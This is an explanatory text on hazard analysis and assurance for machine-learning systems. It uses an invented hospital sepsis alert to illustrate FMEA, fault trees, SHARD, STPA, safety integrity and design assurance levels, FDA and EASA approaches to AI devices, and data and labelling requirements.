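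| Pipeline step | Failure | Effect on the ward | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | The records include few patients from the small group | The alert misses most sepsis cases in that group | Require a minimum number of cases from each group |
| Preprocess data | The software fills in a normal value when a blood test is missing | Patients whose results are late get low scores | Delete known results and see how the scores change |
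| Analyse model | The team reports only overall sensitivity | Nobody notices that sensitivity is 40% in the small group | Report sensitivity for each group |
| Deploy model | The hospital has no way to restore the previous version | A faulty update stays in use | Practise restoring the old version |

The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, where 10 is the worst. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. For the missing blood tests, severity might be 9, because late treatment can kill. Occurrence might be 4. Detection might be 7, because the error would barely change the model's overall accuracy. The risk priority number would then be 9 × 4 × 7 = 252. If the control in the table made the error easy to detect, the detection score might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 72.

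These products can mislead by giving the same score to failures that few hospitals would consider equally urgent. A failure that would kill a patient, but is rare and easy to catch, might score 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. A minor nuisance that is a little more common and harder to catch might score 3 × 4 × 5 = 60.

This problem arises because the scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. If the team relabelled its worst severity as 20, the order of severities would stay the same, but the deadly failure would score 120 while the nuisance still scored 60.

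Real analyses can also rank a less severe failure above a more severe one. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans radiotherapy automatically. The team scored the risk that staff did not fully understand the procedures at 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection, a product of 72. Biased output for some ethnic groups scored 5 × 7 × 3 = 105 and so ranked higher, despite its much lower severity score. A sensible precaution is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product.

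The ML FMEA is useful as a checklist, but its benefits are unproven. Schmitt and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate it on a real project. Some of their remedies also look weak. For example, they recommend automating the creation of model inputs to prevent wrongly scaled data, but an automated process could repeat the same scaling error.

### Fault trees and HAZOP

An FMEA usually deals with one failure at a time, whereas a fault tree shows how failures combine. Engineers write the unwanted event at the top and connect it to its causes through gates. At an AND gate every cause must occur, and at an OR gate one is enough.

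Suppose the top event is late treatment for a patient with sepsis. Staff recognise 60% of cases in time without help and continue their old checks after the alert arrives. Nurses also dismiss one correct alert in ten. Treatment can then be late in two ways:

- The alert misses the case and the staff miss it too: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.
- The alert fires, the nurse dismisses it and the staff do not recognise the case in any other way: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032.

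The total is 0.112, or 56 of the 500 sepsis patients each year. However, the calculation assumes the failures are independent. Unusual symptoms may mislead both the model and the staff. If the staff also missed all 100 cases that the model misses, the first figure would rise from 40 patients to 100.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes fault trees as especially effective for systems made mainly of hardware. Engineers often have failure records for valves and motors, but seldom for a nurse's decision to dismiss an alert. Analysts tend to combine fault trees with other methods. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found 11 studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA. Six studies used STPA.

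In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) used a similar diagram, called a cause tree, to examine a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A standard car-safety analysis, which covered malfunctions, rated the feature as needing no special safety measures because the driver remains responsible. In a second analysis, of harm that occurs without a malfunction, they found that the perception software could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one. The cause tree showed how a problem in the software's training could lead to that error.

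HAZOP dates from the 1960s. SHARD, a version for computer systems, has five prompts: omission, commission, early, late and value. Analysts could apply them to the blood lactate result that travels from the laboratory to the sepsis model:

- Omission: the result never arrives.
- Commission: another patient's result arrives.
- Early: the laboratory sends a provisional result before checking the sample.
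- Late: the result arrives after the model has calculated the score.
- Value: the laboratory uses different units from the model. A normal lactate of 1 millimole per litre is about 9 milligrams per decilitre, and a model that reads the 9 as millimoles would treat a healthy patient as gravely ill.

The STPA table above contains nothing about units. A careful analyst might have found the problem through a loss scenario, but the "value" prompt leads directly to it.

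*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both SHARD and STPA to a two-armed robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. The team first required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands within one second. Using SHARD, they realised that a fast response is dangerous if the patient is not yet in position. They revised the requirement so that the robot first checks that the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after that.

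The researchers decided beforehand to use SHARD for technical faults and STPA for human actions. With STPA, they looked for mistakes such as a radiographer approving a movement without reviewing its safety margins, or a patient moving before the robot has returned to its resting position. The two analyses led them to add seven requirements to the original 19, including a pause after each change of posture. Because the methods were applied to different kinds of problems, the study does not show which would find more if each covered everything.

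### What practitioners think

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked whether people in the machine-learning industry could use these methods for social and ethical risks. They interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies for about an hour each. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, then discussed how the participant might apply it to a system they had assessed before. The researchers alternated which method came first to avoid favouring either.

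Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. Existing practice combined brainstorming, literature searches, technical tests and reviews of how teams worked. Many participants liked the way STPA begins with the people affected and what they stand to lose. FMEA was more familiar, but participants noticed it gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model.

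They expected their employers to be the main obstacle. Companies reward product teams for launching features, and a hazard analysis can delay a launch. Some companies made ethical review optional. One product manager thought companies would need "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. One researcher also raised a technical obstacle, saying it was very hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is the second step of STPA.

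The study provides good evidence of interest in the methods and of obstacles to using them, but little evidence on whether they prevent harm. The participants had no expertise in safety engineering and did not carry out a full analysis. Rismani and colleagues also mention an earlier study of eight practitioners, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

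### Analyses drafted by AI

Hazard analysis is slow, so researchers have tried using language models for part of it. Results so far suggest the models are good at producing ideas but less good at judging them.

Nair and colleagues asked four language models how the radiotherapy software, or the people using it, could fail. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team removed 44 as irrelevant or meaningless and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that earlier expert analyses had not listed. Only three of these scored above 125, the team's threshold for high risk. All three involved checks that staff skipped or that nobody had clearly been told to do. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, though they said their own procedures already guarded against them.

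The models gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because the models rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. A hospital that applied the same threshold to the models' scores would have to prioritize many more failures. The study had no comparison group of experts who spent the same time on a fresh brainstorm, so it is unclear how many of the 79 failures experts could have found without AI.

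The models did worse without human help. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models each write a complete HAZOP worksheet from a diagram of pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19–37% of their accident scenarios were valid. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking or build on their own earlier answers when they carried out STPA alone. These studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current models may make fewer such mistakes.

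A more structured process may help. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that language models can contribute more easily when analysts divide the work into defined steps and record how each result follows from the last, because people can then check it. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool on this principle. For every control action, ordinary software creates a blank entry for each of the four unsafe types. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why that type does not apply. The tool also records every call to the model, and an engineer must give a written reason to export a finished report that fails the tool's automatic checks.

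With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The blank entries prevent the model from skipping any of the four types, but the software creates those entries from a control structure that the model also writes. If the model leaves the night doctor out of that structure, the table will look complete but omit the night doctor too. An engineer therefore has to check the control structure before relying on anything derived from it.

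Reviewers may also give too much weight to an existing draft. Nair and colleagues avoided part of this problem by agreeing on their own scores without looking at the models' scores.

### Can anyone list all the hazards?

Some participants in Rismani and colleagues' study doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for a language model with no defined use or with hundreds of uses. Nobody can list everything that people might ask such a model or do with its answers.

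Analysts can start from the harms that matter in one setting instead of listing every output. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) considers just four clinical hazards for a system that recommends sepsis treatment. Similarly, a hospital that uses a general language model to summarise patients' notes knows who will read the summaries and can work out what would happen if a summary omitted an allergy.

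This answer works for the hospital but much less well for a company that sells the model to all kinds of customers. Rismani and colleagues accept that the methods depend on assumptions about the setting, and that results from one setting may not hold in another. They add that neither method can settle whether a technology should exist.

Even for a narrow system, no analysis can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Hagiwara and colleagues concede this, but claim in the same sentence that their scenarios cover "the full space" of failures between doctors and their system, which is hard to reconcile with the concession. Hazard analysis is still worth doing, because a team can prevent accidents from the hazards it finds before release, even if it misses others.

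A related objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. With the radiotherapy software, for example, an early study of one type of treatment plan found 68 possible failures, a later study of a wider range of plans found 290, and the language models then added 79. Jatho and colleagues admit that STPA depends on the knowledge of the people involved "much more so" than conventional analysis does.

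Teams can reduce this dependence by choosing their members carefully. Jatho and colleagues included a sociologist in the first of their two studies and thought this improved both. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real-time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four physicists experienced in hazard analysis worked with a hospital team, mainly two medical physicists and two radiation therapists, who knew how the department used the machine. Hospitals can also pool what they find. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype database that combines failures from many earlier analyses and lets users add their own.

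These measures help, but teams that rely on a shared list can also miss the same hazards. A better test of the methods would be to have several independent teams analyze the same system and compare the hazards they find. If their findings barely overlapped, a hospital would have good reason to pay for a second analysis.

### The hazard log

Engineers collect the results in a hazard log, which they keep for the life of the system and update after incidents. Its format varies. In their table for the mammography robot, Stefanakos and colleagues recorded each deviation with its causes, effects, existing protection and recommended changes. They also gave it one of four levels, from "high", for a direct or credible path to harm, down to "annoyance". The ML FMEA template adds an owner for each action. An entry for the sepsis alert could combine these fields:

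| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 7 |
| Hazard | A patient with probable sepsis goes more than an hour without antibiotics |
| Cause | The patient develops sepsis after the model has calculated its only score |
| Effect | Septic shock, possibly death |
| Existing protection | Nurses measure vital signs every four hours |
| Level | High |
| Safety constraint | The hospital must reassess every patient for sepsis at least once per shift |
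| Owner | Head of nursing |
| Evidence needed | An audit of 200 patient records that shows whether the checks took place |
| Status | Open |

The entry stays open until the head of nursing has the audit results, because writing the constraint in the log does not protect anyone if the night shift is too busy to carry out the check.

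## How much rigour a system needs

Entry 7 in the hospital's hazard log requires an audit of 200 patient records. The head of nursing could have asked for 20 records, or 2,000, and programmers could test the alert's code for a day or for a year. Safety engineers use assurance levels to decide how much checking to do. They judge how bad a failure could be, assign a matching grade, and look up in a standard how much work that grade requires.

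### Safety integrity levels

The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers assign a level to each safety function, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high. The level limits how often the function may fail:

| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
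|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate at most one burst every 5,000 years. The tank's safety valve can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

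Engineers can estimate this figure for a valve from failure records. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures come from mistakes that were there from the start, and nobody knows how many remain. The standard therefore sets how rigorously software must be developed at each level. At SIL 4, for example, it strongly recommends mathematical proofs about the design and requires safety assessors from a separate organisation.

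### Design assurance levels

Aviation engineers first identify the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. That effect determines the design assurance level (DAL), which sets how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable frequency of that failure, per flight hour | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
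|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No requirement |
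| E | No effect on safety | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The frequencies apply to the failure of a whole aircraft function, and nobody tries to measure them for the software alone.

The infusion pump illustrates the last column, although DO-178C does not apply to it. Suppose its code must stop the motor if there is a large bubble or the door is open. One test with a large bubble runs the line that stops the motor, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the motor keeps running, with no bubble and the door closed. Level A requires a third test, with the door open and no bubble, to show that an open door can stop the motor by itself. The first two tests would pass even if the code were reading the wrong door sensor.

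Higher levels also require more independent verification. At level A, someone other than the author must verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 2 of the 26 at level D.

### Classes in medicine

In medicine, software is graded separately from the whole device. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three classes, from A, the least strict, to C, whereas in aviation A is the strictest level. Failure of Class A software cannot lead to unacceptable risk of injury, failure of Class B software could lead to minor injury, and failure of Class C software could lead to serious injury or death. For every class, developers must write down requirements and test the finished software. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of individual units, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit.

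Developers choosing a class must assume that the software will fail, but they may take account of protection outside it. The sepsis alert might drop from Class C to Class B if nurses checked every patient regardless of the alert. It would belong in Class C again if staff came to rely entirely on it.

A device's class determines how closely a regulator reviews it before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts low-risk devices in Class I, moderate-risk devices in Class II and high-risk devices in Class III. A company can usually sell a Class II device after showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, whereas most Class III devices need a full review of their own evidence. In 2024 the FDA put Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool from the company Prenosis, in Class II.

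A similar product could fall into a higher class in Europe, where software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

### Why learned components strain the scheme

The invented sepsis alert misses 100 cases a year, or about one every 88 hours. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the alert's miss rate is more than 1,000 times too high. A vendor could exclude these misses from the failure count because the alert meets its specification of 80% sensitivity. The SIL would then be no guide to patients' safety, since the vendor could claim a high level for software that leaves 100 patients a year without a warning.

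The rules for software development are also much less useful here. Conventional levels of rigour are based on the idea that more careful work leaves fewer mistakes in the code. The alert's code is one short formula, which programmers can get exactly right, and its misses come from the weights and the data.

Test coverage has the same problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a neural network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The alert's formula has no branches, so scoring one patient also runs all of it. Coverage therefore can't distinguish a thorough test of the alert from a trivial one, even though it separates level A from level C in ordinary software.

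Regulators still have to decide what a developer must do at each level. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describe how European and US regulators have started with less dangerous functions.

### Learned components in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude learned components from levels A and B. It will accept only models that developers have trained before installation, on examples with known answers. A developer cannot claim a lower level by arguing that the model is a small part of a larger system. EASA also expects "learning assurance", meaning evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

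The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned systems. Test results apply to the version tested, and a system that changed in flight would soon differ from it.

The FAA prefers to work out its requirements on real projects, beginning with ones that could do little harm. Collins Aerospace proposed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Because the pilot makes the decision, it was a level D project.

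Collins began with a paper that described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved document called an issue paper. The network had to meet the same level as conventional software would have.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that regulators can certify learned components under existing processes. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly a company's account of its own success. The trial was also easy in ways that a sepsis alert is not. A poor recommendation mostly wastes fuel, and if the older algorithm gives good answers, engineers can use it to check the network on any number of flights. Hospitals have no such algorithm for sepsis. The agreement is useful evidence about level D, but little evidence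 of whether a learned component could ever meet level A.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA has two sets of AI proposals in progress, both listed in its September overview for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). One is a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, from 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act and hopes to extend them later to parts of aviation the Act doesn't name. The other is a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, from 3 June 2026, which offers guidance for companies that want to apply before the rules are settled. The previous issue dates from March 2024.

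The overview also grades AI from 0 to 3 according to how a system and its users divide the work. Level 0 covers automated handling of information with no link to a decision. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These grades are separate from assurance levels, and a system needs both. For example, a level 1 system that advises pilots could still need a demanding assurance level if they had no time to question its advice.

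A joint international committee is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. At the time of Bezzecchi and colleagues' paper, the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D. Its members had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA's September overview does not mention the standard.

EASA was concerned that the draft would arrive too late for the agency's own rulemaking. The FAA objected that the draft dealt mainly with the development process and too little with the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and then to show that the installed system meets them.

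The FAA's objection seems right for learned components. A careful process can still produce a model that misses 60% of the sepsis cases in a small group, and only measuring the model's performance on that group would reveal this. Measurement also has limits, especially when failures must be as rare as level A requires, so a process standard is still worth having.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

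Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, makes the problem harder for medical regulators. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, according to a government spokesperson quoted by the trade publication MedTech Dive. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might regulate devices that use generative AI.

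FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance or draft guidance. The agency states on its page for the document that the paper does not propose any policy change or set out what evidence companies should submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years after the plan.

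**The grid.** The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows what the function does, and the other shows how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four kinds of activity. A hospital assistant built on a language model could perform all of them:

| Activity | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
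| Non-directive | Summarise a patient's signs of infection |
| Action-directing | Advise the doctor to start antibiotics |
| Action-taking with professional supervision | Place an order for antibiotics that the doctor can stop |
| Fully autonomous | Order antibiotics without a doctor's involvement |

An error in any row of the table could be deadly. If the summary leaves out a dangerously low blood pressure, a doctor may miss septic shock. The further down the table a system is, the less opportunity a person has to catch its mistakes. Lenz, an expert on device regulation, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The comparison holds only if people actually check, because a busy doctor who approves every order adds little protection.

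The boundaries between activities can blur, and a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognise a bad answer. The agency asks a similar question about generalists and specialists.

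The grid cannot yet be used to set an assurance level. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each region would require. The grid also does not help a developer decide whether a function counts as a medical device.

Companies usually test device software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA thinks the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative AI, so it is considering a competency assessment inspired by the way doctors qualify, with exams followed by supervised practice. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the assessment would cover the final device as its users will meet it, so good results for the underlying language model would not be enough.

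The exams would be benchmarks, which are reusable sets of test questions and cases. They could cover clinical knowledge, analysis, communication, safe behaviour and the handling of unfamiliar cases. For a device that acts on its own, they could also test whether it plans and carries out several steps safely.

The company would then seek clinical confirmation, because benchmarks may not reveal problems with real users or patients. It might run the device on past patients' data or have clinicians judge its answers. It could also use "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on live cases but has no effect on care. Engineers could compare the hospital assistant's advice with what doctors did, without putting any patient at risk. They would not learn whether doctors follow bad advice, since no doctor would see it. A prospective study, in which clinicians use the device and researchers track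 the results, could answer that question, but the FDA does not think every device needs one.

Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. She also identifies a more serious gap, which is that the FDA does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose answers vary. A test needs a pass mark, and that normally comes from the device's requirements. This is the specification problem again, because someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable and how many bad ones are too many.

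The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks how to handle changes to a device's language model when another company owns the model. One idea is for the model's developer to voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which device makers could then refer to in their applications.

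Whether this is a good exchange depends on how quickly monitoring would find a problem. Suppose the hospital approves the sepsis alert believing its sensitivity is 80%, when it is actually 60%. With about 42 sepsis cases a month, staff would expect roughly 33 correct alerts and get 25. Chance alone is unlikely to cause a shortfall that large, so the hospital could discover the problem within a month, after about eight additional misses, provided somebody checks which patients had sepsis, including those without an alert. In the small group, with about four cases a month, a bad result would be much harder to distinguish from chance. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for some evidence about common errors, but a poor one for evidence about rare errors or small groups.

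### What the FDA heard

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The comments gave widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would classify a device the same way. It warns that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design products to fit the categories instead of to address the risk. If advising a doctor to "consider antibiotics" needed only benchmarks, while "start antibiotics" needed a clinical study, a company would have a reason to choose the softer wording, even if doctors reacted to both the same way. The same problem can arise with any set of levels, and the FDA has already recognised one form of it by treating advice as directive even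 when it comes with a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing specific tasks to find where the device is unreliable. This is a sound objection. A doctor who passes an exam has probably learned much that the exam did not cover, but developers can't assume the same of a language model. The FDA could meet most of the objection by keeping its tests close to the intended use, as it already seems to plan.

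Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Some of the support for more monitoring comes from outside the industry. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Device makers have been less keen on new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups urged the FDA to use its existing controls when it asked about monitoring AI devices in 2025. Lenz also doubts that much will change. The FDA has previously allowed some questions about a device's effectiveness to be settled with evidence gathered after approval, but in her experience it has been reluctant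 to do so.

People also disagree about who should do the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is fair for the model itself, which a hospital usually can't inspect. But a developer can't see whether nurses on a particular ward have stopped reading the alerts, so the hospital has to do some of the monitoring.

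### The EU AI Act and medical devices

Unlike the FDA's paper, the EU's AI Act is binding law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software in Class IIa or above generally needs this outside assessment, so the sepsis alert would be high-risk. The manufacturer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records, provide for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust.

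As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers aviation, where the duties take effect through the sector's own rules. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to such proposals and can change them, so a manufacturer should check the text in force before planning around either date.

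## Requirements, data and disciplined development

Whatever the sepsis alert's assurance level, its developers have to decide what it is for, put numbers in its requirements, collect suitable data and keep track of what they built. Advanced techniques add little if these basics are wrong. For example, a sophisticated measure of a model's uncertainty is no help if the training records already contained the answer.

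### Intended use and operational domain

"Detects sepsis" is too vague a statement of intended use to test. A better one would be that a sepsis alert prompts nurses on adult general wards to examine a patient for sepsis before any doctor has begun treatment. EASA's September overview suggests that regulators also ask what a system should not be used for. For this alert, the excluded uses might be ruling out sepsis and any use in children, maternity or intensive care.

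The developers then describe the operational domain as a list of parameters, each with a range. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 explains how to do this for aircraft. Some ranges depend on other parameters, such as age. For example, a resting pulse of 130 is normal in a newborn but alarming in a 70-year-old. The list also covers properties of the equipment that supplies the data, such as how much a camera's images blur when it vibrates. For the sepsis alert, it would include the type of laboratory analyser and how long results take to arrive.

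EASA allows the model's domain to be narrower than the domain of the surrounding system. The alert's developers might exclude patients whose heart medicine slows their pulse, because the model scores them inaccurately. Those patients are still on the ward, so the software has to recognise them and the hospital needs another way to check them.

### From a hazard to a number

The hazard log already includes a patient with probable sepsis going more than an hour without antibiotics. Suppose the hospital decides that staff must recognise at least 88% of sepsis cases in time, in every patient group. This is a system requirement because it covers the nurses and doctors as well as the software.

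The fault tree's figures turn it into a requirement for the model. Staff miss 40% of cases without help, and nurses act on 90% of correct alerts. If the model's sensitivity is s, then:

share recognised in time = 1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.9 × s)

For staff to recognise 88% of cases in time, the model's sensitivity, s, has to be at least 78%, which the developers might round up to 80%. In the small group, where sensitivity is only 40%, staff would recognise 74% of cases in time, so the alert falls short of the 88% target there. The formula assumes that the model and the staff miss different patients independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, 80% is too low, so the developers should check past records for this overlap before they set the required sensitivity.

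To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the developers need about 246 sepsis cases from the small group alone, but the hospital sees only 50 a year.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Staff recognise at least 88% of sepsis cases in time, in every patient group |
| Model | Sensitivity is at least 80% in every group and specificity at least 90%, counting only alerts that come before any order for sepsis tests or treatment |
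| Data | The test set contains at least 246 sepsis cases from each group, none of them used in training |

Even then, the alert would have to detect about 85% of the 246 cases for the developers to be confident that its true detection rate is above 80%.

ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, calls for two-way links between each AI safety requirement and its data requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example for the hands-free driving feature described earlier. They derive nine requirements from one sentence, which states that the car must use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on a suitable road. One of the nine is that accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.

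Another requirement sets two very different error limits. At least 99% of classifications must be correct, and no more than one may be false in ten hours. The software calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so the first limit would permit 1,800 errors while the second permits one. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the list only as a proof of concept, but a real team would have to notice this discrepancy.

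### Scenarios and coverage

The National Academies recommend that developers begin data work with a scenario catalogue, which divides the operational domain into the situations expected in use. For a sepsis alert, these could include an older patient with sepsis but no fever, a patient with a raised pulse and temperature after surgery, and a patient whose blood results are late. The developers set an accuracy target for each scenario and specify how much data it needs. They can then detect poor performance in a rare scenario even when average performance is good.

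Collecting extra cases of rare situations makes the model overestimate how likely those situations are. Suppose the developers train the model on equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, although only 5% of real admissions have it. A patient whose true risk is 5% would then get a score of about 50%. The developers have to correct the scores, a step called calibration, using data with the same mix of patients as the wards. The National Academies note that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided it closely matches the data the system will receive in use.

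One method in EASA's paper for checking whether the data cover the domain is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the examples in every combination. This soon becomes impractical. Five parameters with four ranges each give 1,024 combinations, and the hospital has only 500 sepsis cases a year. To check the trained model's performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of parameters, which is much more manageable because any two of the five have 16 combinations between them, with an average of 31 cases in each. Checking pairs can still miss a problem that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as when an elderly patient on heart medicine is missing a lactate result. EASA accepts that judging completeness takes extensive expert work, case by case.

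The hospital should be one of the parameters. Laboratories, record systems and test-ordering habits differ between sites, and a model trained at one site can learn that site's habits.

### Labels

Someone has to label which past patients had sepsis, and those labels determine what the model learns and how well it appears to perform. EASA expects developers to write annotation rules and check the labels against them, even if another company does the labelling.

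Even a low rate of label errors matters a great deal when the condition is rare. Suppose the records correctly label all 500 sepsis patients but also label 2% of the other 9,500 as having sepsis. Those 190 wrong labels mean that 28% of the "sepsis" patients in the data don't have it. The alert detects 400 of the real cases and, at its usual false alarm rate, fires for 19 of the wrongly labelled patients. Its measured sensitivity would be 419 out of 690, or 61%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. A hospital could therefore reject a good model, or accept a bad one if the model repeated the errors in the labels. Having two doctors independently review a sample of records, and reporting how often they disagree, would at least show how large the problem is.

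Missing values need similar care. EASA's paper mentions filling a gap with the average value, which may be reasonable for a missing radar plot. But a lactate result can be missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test or because the laboratory is overloaded, and filling in the average hides the reason.

### Separate data sets and leakage

EASA requires three separate data sets. Developers fit the model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and check the result on the test set. Despite its name, the validation set has little to do with validation in the engineering sense. EASA expects the sets to be strictly independent for critical functions but may accept some shared data for less critical ones.

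The developers of the alert should keep all of a patient's admissions in either the training set or the test set. If the records are split at random, a patient with three admissions could end up in both sets, and the model could do well by recognising the patient. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. Almost half had split the data by record instead of by person, which can make a model look far more accurate than it is. The developers should also keep back at least one whole hospital for testing, because patients at the same site share equipment and staff.

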